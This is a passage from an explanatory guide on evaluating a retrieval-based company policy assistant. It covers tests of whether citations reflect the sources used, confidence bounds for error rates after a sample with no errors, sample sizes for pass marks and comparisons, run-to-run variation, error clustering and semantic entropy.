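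Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, but that probably doesn't explain why their figure, 57%, is so much higher. It came from passages the model had not cited, where a control should give a figure close to zero. The different model and the looser citation format are more likely reasons.

### What a moved citation proves

The model may still have used the Ledger article both times. Writing the name and choosing the citation can be separate steps, and the planted words may have affected only the choice of citation.

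Some evidence for this comes from inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones made the model add a citation. Much depended on whether the question and the document named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that the citation can come from a shallow matching process that runs alongside the answering. The study tested only one small model on short, templated questions, but its findings fit the Ledger case well.

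A moved citation is therefore good evidence that citations don't reliably show where statements came from, but weak evidence that the model didn't use the original source. A citation that doesn't move is also weak evidence that the model used the source, since it could have answered from training and still picked the best-matching passage both times.

Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise another objection. The altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not read a sample of the moved citations by hand, which would show how often this is plausible. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so the position may account for part of the effect.

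### Changing or removing the source

Another approach is to change the fact in the source and see whether the answer changes with it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, so it had followed them. But when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037, the true date, and cited two of the passages.

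Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable answers kept the original number. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers included a citation, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages.

Two details of the method change the rates considerably. At first the researchers did not edit passage titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Editing the titles as well cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model also kept the original year more often when the false one was further away, in 16.3% of cases at 120 to 200 years compared with 4.6% at 2 to 5 years. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good judgement, so the smaller changes give the fairer test.

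Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not distinguish answers given from memory from answers that followed the passages. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees. That explanation works for unedited documents but not for this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the original number. A cited passage therefore did not support an answer that kept that number, and a good entailment model should have detected the mismatch. The result mostly shows that these entailment models were weak.

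A more fundamental limit is that the edit only shows whether the model follows the passage or its training when the two conflict. In ordinary use they often agree, and a model that doesn't repeat a false date from the edited passage may still have relied on the original passage when the date was correct.

Testers can check whether a model used a source by removing it and asking the question again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) withhold one piece of information and run the question four more times. When the model's original answer was the one the information pointed to, they count the information as influential if at most one rerun repeats that answer, and as non-influential if three or four do. They discard cases with two. The repeats guard against mistaking random variation for influence.

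Asking the model what it relied on takes much less work, but it works badly. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models whether their answers depended on a suggestion from the user. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on suggestions that changed the answer and suggestions that didn't, ranged from 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.66. These results are for user suggestions, and the same models might do better or worse on retrieved passages.

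An answer that stays the same after the cited passage is removed is hard to interpret, because the model may have used the passage the first time and relied on its training the second. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) measured this effect on how often models hedged when judging new research. Replacing a closely related earlier paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the model did not remember that paper, but by only 14 if it did.

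The fact may also appear somewhere else in the documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a survey report that states one percentage in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. They selected questions whose facts had such copies, then hid the standard location first and every copy they knew of second. In four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. A tester who stopped after the first step would have wrongly concluded that those answers did not depend on the document. Even hiding every known copy can't show which one the model used.

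A changed answer can also mislead. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed passages one at a time for a single question and reported that seven uncited sources had influenced the answer. But they usually labelled a source influential if removing it changed the wording and citations by at least the median amount, so about half of the sources would get the label whatever the model did.

For the policy assistant, changing the source is probably the most useful of these tests because it simulates a policy change. The company can copy its index, replace "five days" with "six days" and "31 March" with "30 April" in the copy wherever they refer to carry-over, and repeat the holiday questions. If the assistant still answers "five days", the testers should first check whether they missed a copy of the old rule. If it answers "six days", they will have some evidence that it can adapt to a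 policy change, but they still won't know how it produced the original answer.

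## What a sample without errors shows, and how large a sample must be

The judge flagged none of the policy assistant's 300 answers, and management wants to know which error rates this rules out. The calculation is simplest if the judge missed no errors, the questions resemble those staff will ask, and the answers are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. The company can't be sure that any of these conditions holds, so the result may be weaker evidence of a low error rate than the calculation implies.

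### The upper bound after zero errors

Suppose a share p of the assistant's answers is unsupported. The probability that n independent answers are all supported is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, ten answers would all be supported about 60% of the time, but 100 answers only about 0.6% of the time.

The upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

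p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 answers, this gives 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean.

There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

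| Answers, all supported | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% (meaningless) |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A single answer without confabulation is compatible with any confabulation rate up to 95%, because even an assistant that confabulated 95% of the time would get one answer in 20 right. The shortcut is close to the exact bound for samples of about 30 answers or more. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many answers.

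Surgeons faced the same problem earlier. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from four in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The higher figure corresponds to only about 25 patients, and a series that small could include no such injuries even if the surgery were very dangerous.

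For the policy assistant, a bound of 0.99% still allows about 99 unsupported answers among next year's 10,000. The test also does little to distinguish between rates below the bound. An assistant that confabulates in 0.5% of its answers would produce 300 in a row without a confabulation 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

The 3 in the rule depends on the confidence level. If a hospital wants 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and 300 answers without errors only rule out error rates above 1.5%.

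The company learns nothing more about its answers by counting statements instead. If the 300 answers contain 900 statements, all supported, the bound is 0.33% per statement, compared with 1% per answer. But an answer with three independent statements, each with a 0.33% chance of being unsupported, has a 0.99% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

### How likely a test is to catch an error

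Someone planning a test usually starts from the other end and asks how many answers it would take to expose a given error rate. The probability of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of answers contain errors, testers need 299 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, so the company's test was only just large enough. At an error rate of 0.1%, the test had about a 26% chance of finding one, and the testers would have needed 2,995 answers to raise that chance to 95%.

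Finding common errors takes far fewer answers than finding rare ones. If 10% of answers are unsupported, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 5% are unsupported, the same chance requires 59 answers. Trying a few dozen questions after each change is therefore a sensible way for developers to look for faults. But 30 answers without an error are a poor reason to stop looking, because the error rate could still be 9.5%.

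A run without errors cannot prove that the assistant never makes things up, because the upper bound on the error rate never reaches zero, but a single unsupported answer disproves that claim once a person has confirmed it. One error has little effect on the estimated rate, however. If the judge had correctly flagged one of the 300 answers, the upper bound would have risen from 0.99% to 1.57%.

For the same reason, verifying a very low advertised rate takes a very large sample. To confirm Pieces Technologies' figure of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence by testing alone, someone would have to check nearly 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations.

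### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluations report an error rate with a margin from the normal approximation, which most introductory statistics courses teach. With an observed rate of r in n answers, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

The square root uses the observed rate to estimate how much that rate would vary from sample to sample. When r is zero, the square root is zero too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For the policy assistant, this would imply that the error rate is certainly zero, and three clean answers would give the same interval as 300. The bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed one and measures how much they differ, fails in the same way, because every sample drawn from 300 clean answers is also clean. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, researchers who saw no adverse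 events commonly reported no interval at all.

The formula is also unreliable when there are a few errors, even in fairly large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the 95% interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%. It contains the true rate 94.5% of the time in samples of 591, but only 79.2% of the time in samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of the total. For these samples, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% with 591 answers and just below it with 592, so at 592 all of their intervals miss the true rate.

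Three other methods avoid the collapse:

- The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper bound is the rate at which a result with this few errors would have a probability of 5%. With zero errors, it is the same as the bound derived above.
- The Wilson method keeps the normal approximation but works out the variation from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. A candidate rate of 0.5% implies some variation even if the sample contained no errors, so the interval keeps its width.
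- Bayesian methods start with a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each rate was before the test, and update it with the results. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

This table applies them to the company's test, and to the same test with one error. All the figures are one-sided 95% upper bounds.

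| Method | 0 errors in 300 | 1 error in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.88% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 1.48% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 1.30% |

With one error, only the normal approximation would let the company announce a rate below 1%. Statistical software can cause the opposite confusion because it usually returns a two-sided interval by default. For zero errors in 300, the top of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.22%, which is above 1%.

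Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated language model evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal level even on small tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

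The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in this simulation because they were based on the assumption that every accuracy was equally likely, and the simulation drew accuracies in exactly that way. Under those conditions, a 95% Bayesian interval must contain the true value 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the assumption was wrong, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. Wilson's interval did well without the help of a matching prior. But average coverage over all accuracies from 0 to 1 is a poor guide to coverage for assistants that are nearly always right. For them, the normal approximation's coverage can be much lower than 92.5%, as Brown and colleagues' example shows.

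The recommendation also concerns two-sided intervals, whereas a release decision depends on the upper bound. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott (2009) warn that a method that works well for two-sided intervals can work poorly for one-sided ones, because its errors at the two ends may cancel out in a two-sided interval. In their calculations for samples of 30, the coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals never fell below the stated confidence level, but that of Jeffreys intervals fell well below it when the true rate was close to 0% or 100%.

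The same problem arises with the company's sample. An assistant with a true error rate just above the Jeffreys bound of 0.64% would still produce 300 answers without an error about 15% of the time, and each time the bound would be too low. For Wilson's bound of 0.89%, this would happen about 7% of the time. Clopper-Pearson is probably the better choice when understating the error rate is the more serious mistake. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for how much longer its intervals are and how much larger a sample it needs. Here the increase in sample size is modest, since 334 answers without an error would bring the Clopper-Pearson bound down to Wilson's bound for 300.

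### What a prior adds

The 95% in a Clopper-Pearson bound describes how the method performs over many tests. People often misread it as the probability that this assistant's error rate is below 0.99%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and after a sample without errors, the choice of prior strongly affects the result.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, illustrate this with a contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before some scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, and a uniform prior gives nearly the same bound. Other priors that statisticians call uninformative give much lower bounds, some of them arbitrarily close to zero. A uniform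 prior is also implausible here, because it assigns a 50% chance that the new agent causes serious reactions in more than half of patients.

They prefer a prior based on what doctors already knew. Its mean is 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 cases without an event, that upper bound falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

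This is reasonable if the old agent is a good guide to the new one. A company with a new assistant rarely has such a guide, and a team that hopes to release its product can persuade itself to accept an optimistic prior. A company that uses a prior should also publish the bound from the 300 answers alone, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance came from the test.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. Their example is one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's bound as the test's false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With a prior based on expert advice, the researchers calculated 5.3%. The disorder looked less likely under the bound because it assumed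 a high false-positive rate, even though that assumption seems cautious.

The personnel department would make a similar mistake with the policy assistant if it took 99 as the number of bad answers to expect next year, because 99 is close to the worst case. The expected number is 33 under a uniform prior and 17 under the Jeffreys prior, so even the best guess is quite uncertain.

### Setting a pass mark

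Management might decide to release the assistant only if its error rate is below 1%. The testers then need a rule, fixed in advance, under which an assistant with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The smallest sample that meets this requirement is 299 answers, with no errors allowed. The testers can also allow one error in 473 answers or two in 628. The last four columns of the table give the chance of passing at different true error rates.

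| Answers | Errors allowed | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 41% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 59% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 71% | 97% |

All three plans protect users equally well against an assistant at the 1% limit, but they differ in how often an assistant well within the limit fails. One with a true error rate of 0.3% fails the 299-answer plan 59% of the time, because that plan allows no unsupported answers. It fails the 628-answer plan 29% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the testers would need about 773 answers, with up to three errors allowed.

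The smallest plan suits a company that expects almost no errors or can't afford more checking. A company that expects an error rate of 0.3% will probably save money with a larger plan, since a failed test leads to an investigation and a second round of questions.

The testers must choose one plan and keep to it. Suppose they test 299 answers, find one error, and continue to 473 to try to pass under the one-error rule. If they find another error, they continue to 628. Each rule on its own gives an assistant with a 1% error rate a 5% chance of passing, but this procedure gives it three chances, for a total of about 9%. Testing in stages is legitimate if the testers plan the stages beforehand and set stricter limits at each one.

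### Telling two systems apart

Companies often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, which takes far more data than checking one version against a limit. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each system is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good systems to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For error rates of 1% and 2%, the term in square brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so each system must answer about 2,300 questions. The formula's normal approximation is acceptable here because the two samples would contain about 23 and 46 errors.

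| True error rates | Answers needed per system |
|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

With 200 answers per system, an evaluation will usually detect a drop in the error rate from 20% to 10%. A drop from 1% to 0.5% is the same relative change, but detecting it takes more than 20 times as many answers because the errors are so rare.

With only 300 answers each, systems with error rates of 1% and 2% would make about three and six errors on average. In about one comparison in five, the worse system would make no more errors than the better one. Even if the counts were exactly three and six, the probability that the system with three errors has the lower true error rate would be only about 83%, assuming uniform priors. Bowyer and colleagues list such direct probability statements as a benefit of Bayesian methods, and this one is arguably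 more useful to a manager than a statement that the difference is not statistically significant.

Giving both systems the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Some questions are hard for any system, perhaps because the policy is badly written, and if the systems answer different questions, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. Using the same questions removes that source of variation. The comparison then depends only on the questions on which exactly one system fails.

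The saving depends on how often both systems fail on the same questions. Suppose again that the error rates are 1% and 2%. If half of the better system's errors fall on questions that the other system also gets wrong, about 1,600 shared questions are enough for 80% power. If all of them do, about 780 are enough. If the systems fail independently, the number stays at about 2,300, though the testers still write one set of questions instead of two.

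The analysis has to use the pairing, which is lost if a team records only each system's total number of errors. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons, mostly with systems that tended to fail together, and found that the intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap were again too narrow on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that takes the pairing into account. They also consider it reasonable to treat the two sets of results as separate samples, which is simpler but usually gives wider intervals.

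### What published evaluations are large enough to show

*Local Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Document QA* (Astrino, 2025) describes a system much like the policy assistant. The system answers questions from an organisation's documents without sending them to an outside provider. A language model judged 500 answers on each of two public question sets. On SQuAD, whose questions all have an answer in a Wikipedia passage, it flagged four answers (0.8%), with a reported 95% interval of 0.4% to 2.0%. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 1.8%. If the judge was right, the result supports a claim that fewer than 2% of answers to such questions are unsupported, but not that fewer than 1% are. Supporting the 1% claim with four errors would take 913 answers.

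Astrino chose a sample of 500 because it kept the interval within about two percentage points of the observed rate at an affordable cost. That margin is good precision for a rate of 6%, but it is more than twice a rate of 0.8%. Evaluators who expect few errors should therefore base the sample size on the upper bound they need instead of a fixed margin.

The sample is large enough to show that the other question set, MS MARCO, was harder. Astrino reports that the judge flagged 6.2% of those answers, but also gives a success rate of 96.8%, which implies that it flagged 3.2%, so one of the figures must be wrong. With 500 answers per set, either 3.2% or 6.2% would be clearly higher than SQuAD's 0.8%.

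*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) used much smaller samples to compare methods of detecting hallucinations. Four small models each answered 50 questions in each of three subject areas, for 200 answers per area. The hallucination rate in the worst area was 37 times the rate in the best. These samples are large enough to show that the areas differ, but too small to estimate the ratio precisely. The rate in the worst area cannot exceed 100%, so the rate in the best was at most 2.7%, or five answers in 200. Five errors in 200 are compatible with true rates from about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the true ratio could be half or three times the reported one. The detectors also had at most five hallucinations to find in the best area, which is too few to rank them.

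A study can also test many systems on few questions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared 450 configurations of retrieval systems, varying parts such as the embedding model, the reranker and the checks on the final answer. The main experiment measured faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved text supports the claims in an answer, on only 56 questions per configuration. Even if all 56 of a configuration's answers had been fully supported, its true rate of unsupported answers could have been as high as 5.2%.

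But Levy and colleagues mainly wanted to know which parts matter, and for that they could average over the 122 configurations in which they measured faithfulness. One part, an automatic check that can reject or revise an answer, had four settings, so each setting appeared in about 30 configurations on average and affected about 1,700 answers. That is enough to detect fairly small differences between settings on these questions. The check's setting accounted for about 22% of the variation in faithfulness, and the choice of embedding model for less than 2%.

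Levy and colleagues' comparison of four complete systems shows which differences a modest sample can resolve. The fastest system had an average faithfulness score of 0.524, and the two most thorough ones had 0.911 and 0.916. The gap between the fastest system and the thorough ones is far too large to be due to chance. The gap of 0.005 between the thorough ones is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either, so the study can't show which is more faithful. Levy and colleagues call some of their other comparisons underpowered and present the four systems as candidates for further validation.

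However, averaging over configurations does not correct for the choice of questions. The 1,700 answers for each setting all respond to the same 56 questions. If those questions happen to suit one setting, every configuration that uses it will benefit, and only testing new questions, rather than more configurations, can reveal the problem.

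## Repeated runs and errors that occur together

The upper bound of 0.99% assumed that the assistant's 300 answers were independent, but they come in groups of five, with each group about a single document. The company also asked each question only once, and an assistant can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

### Why the same question gets different answers

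A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Once two runs pick different tokens, the rest of the answer can differ too. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

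Repeated runs of the same prompt often give different answers even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this variation in commercial models. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the calculation. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

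The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with under 2 points for an ordinary chat model of the same size. Policy answers are also much shorter than chains of mathematical reasoning, so the effect on them is probably small. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly vary, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

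Retrieval can add more variation. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that the core vector search can return identical results every time, so a system that only embeds the question and fetches the closest chunks need not vary in what it retrieves. Retrieval does vary in agentic systems, where the model decides what to search for. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions to a deployed product-documentation assistant ten times each. The assistant found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

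Gupta and colleagues then had a language model compare every pair of answers to the same question, and it judged that the answers differed in about a quarter of the pairs. Of these pairs, 43.9% first diverged in their searches, most often because one run started with more parallel searches than the other. Another 18.0% had the same searches and diverged only in the writing, including 185 pairs whose answers contradicted each other. In one run the assistant answered that users cannot reset a production sandbox, and in another that they can, "with caution". A test with one run per question would have recorded only one of these answers.

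The documents and the model also change over time. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) tested 400 questions twice with a small index and twice with a larger one that contained it. Answers disagreed in 10.9% of comparisons within the same index and 21.1% across the two, so about half of the disagreement across indexes would have occurred without any change to the index. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. In 800 comparisons across the two indexes, 46 answers stopped matching the reference, 34 started to, and another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to a different one. A company that adds documents to its index may therefore see the same score while staff get different answers. Ning and Li note that hosted models can also change between service versions, even if the company changes nothing.

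Staff will phrase the same question in different ways, and repeating it word for word misses that variation. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, varied the patient's gender, race and writing style in medical questions. Writing style had the largest effect on whether three small models recommended treatment, though the direction of the effect sometimes depended on which model judged the answers. Run-to-run variation can still be a large part of the total. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11% to 34% of the variance on a creative task, finding uses for plastic bottles, to repeated runs of the same model and prompt. The share for policy questions could be quite different.

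### More questions or more runs

Current practice for handling this variation largely goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applied standard methods from other sciences to language model tests. If testers ask n independent questions and run each one K times, then

Variance of the measured error rate = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ n

B is the variance between questions, which is large if some questions have much higher error rates than others. W is the average variance between runs of the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the part of the estimate's variance that comes from W, while adding questions reduces both parts.

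Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are unsupported. If it fails on the same 2% of questions in every run, W is zero and ten runs are no better than one. If instead it has a 2% chance of failing on each question, B is zero and ten runs of 300 questions are as good as one run of 3,000.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found results much closer to the first case. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. They used a low temperature and no retrieval, so a policy assistant's answers may vary more between runs.

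The extreme case is running a single question many times. If the assistant answers the holiday question correctly in all 100 independent runs, its error rate on that question is probably below 3%, but the company has learned nothing about the assistant's answers about expenses.

For a fixed number of answers, new questions are always at least as informative as repeats. They also cost more, since someone has to write them. The most efficient number of runs is

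K = √((W × cost of a question) ÷ (B × cost of a run))

With the median values that Zhou and colleagues measured, the best number of runs per question is 0.53 times the square root of the cost ratio. If writing a question costs 50 times as much as generating and checking an answer, that is about four runs. A company would need a pilot with two or three runs to estimate its own B and W. Repeats also help find intermittent faults. A question that fails 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing one run, but a 33% chance of passing all five if it is run five times.

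Repeats are more useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same questions. Pairing removes much of the variance between questions, so a larger share of what remains comes from differences between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons the variance between runs was usually larger than the remaining variance between questions. On a benchmark of 164 programming questions, two models that each solve about half need a gap of 11 percentage points for statistical significance if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

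Miller advises testers against setting the temperature to zero to make results vary less, unless users will get the same setting. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between runs has become variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's example, where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the lowest variance that testers can reach by repeating questions.

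### Errors that share a document

If a break between chunks separates the heading "Employees hired before 2015" from the rules under it, the assistant may apply those rules to everyone and give unsupported answers to several of the five questions on that document. If documents have faults like this, five supported answers on one document are weaker evidence than five on different documents.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly errors cluster. It is 0 if answers on the same document are no more alike than answers on different documents, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second answer on a document is unsupported if the first one is. With m questions per document,

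Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. With five questions per document and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The company's 300 answers therefore provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from about 1% to about 3%.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
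| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 | 2.95% |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 4.9% |

A test without errors can't show how errors cluster, so the company has to take ρ from another source. Miller reports standard errors for three benchmarks with and without a correction for clustering, which allow ρ to be roughly estimated. DROP, a reading test, has about 16 questions per passage, and its corrected standard error is three times the uncorrected one, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. The estimate is about 0.3 for MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading test. The company's value of 0.5 is therefore cautious but plausible, although errors are far more common on these benchmarks than they seem to be for the policy assistant.

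The 3% is also an approximation, because the design effect describes how clustering changes the variance, while a zero-error bound depends on the probability of a sample with no errors. If each document has its own error rate and ρ is 0.5, the exact bound is between about 1.7% and 2.6%, so 3% is somewhat too pessimistic. The bound is at the top of that range when the assistant fails on about half of the questions on a few documents and on none elsewhere. The 4.9% bound needs no estimate of ρ, because it counts each document as a single observation.

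All of these bounds treat the 60 documents as a sample from a larger set, but the company has only 60 and tested them all. If management cares only about those documents as they stand, and the five questions on each are a random sample of what staff ask about it, the bound of 0.99% still holds for questions spread equally across the documents. But because policies change, and a tester who writes five questions in one sitting may base several on the same paragraph, the 3% figure is better for a claim about next year.

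Zhou and colleagues faced the same choice with their 99 programming problems. When they treated every run as independent, their confidence intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99.

The design effect also applies to repeated runs, with m as the number of runs per question. Suppose the company runs its 300 questions five times and the judge flags none of the 1,500 answers. If the answers were independent, the bound would be 0.2%. With the median correlation between runs that Zhou and colleagues measured, 0.74, the 1,500 answers carry only as much information as about 380 independent ones. Before any allowance for shared documents, the bound is then 0.8%, only 0.2 percentage points lower than with a single run.

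If a test does find errors, the testers can use a cluster bootstrap instead of assuming a value for ρ. They draw 60 documents at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and keep all five answers on each document together. They calculate the error rate, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of these rates as the interval. Drawing answers individually would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow. Khan and Bhuyan used this method for their planting test, with questions in place of documents.

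When the sample contains no errors, the cluster bootstrap fails just as the ordinary bootstrap does, because every resample also has none. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero in this case.

### From statements to answers

Errors can also cluster within an answer, because its statements often rely on the same passages. If a share q of statements is unsupported and an answer contains k independent statements, the chance that at least one is unsupported is

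1 − (1 − q)^k

If 2% of statements are unsupported, errors are independent, and each answer has ten statements, 18% of answers contain at least one unsupported statement. If errors cluster so strongly that every answer is either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, the rate is 2%.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the SourceCheckup study, provides real data for checking whether errors occur together. GPT-4 with web search, now a very old model, averaged 6.18 statements per response. The sources supported 69.4% of the statements, and 54.3% of the responses had every statement supported. If errors had been independent, only about 10% of responses of average length would have been fully supported, so the errors clustered strongly.

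Part of the reason is that more than 20% of the responses gave no sources, so all of their statements failed together. If those responses were of average length and made up exactly 20%, the sources supported about 87% of the statements in the rest. If errors were independent, about 42% of the remaining responses would then be fully supported, but about 68% were. Missing sources therefore explain roughly half of the gap. Some kinds of question were also much harder than others. Close to 80% of responses to questions from Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with around 30% for questions from a Reddit forum.

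Because errors occur together, estimating the rate of unsupported statements from the rate of unsupported answers, or the reverse, can be badly wrong. Here, 46% of answers were unsupported. If errors were independent, that would imply that 9% of statements were unsupported, but the actual figure was 31%. A company that wants the rate of unsupported answers should count those answers directly.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

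Variation between runs can also help to find errors. If the assistant answers "five days" in one run and "ten days" in the next, at least one answer is probably wrong, and a program can notice this without reading the policy. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect arbitrary errors, turns this idea into a score. The program asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "five days" and "one working week" count as the same answer. It then calculates

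Entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

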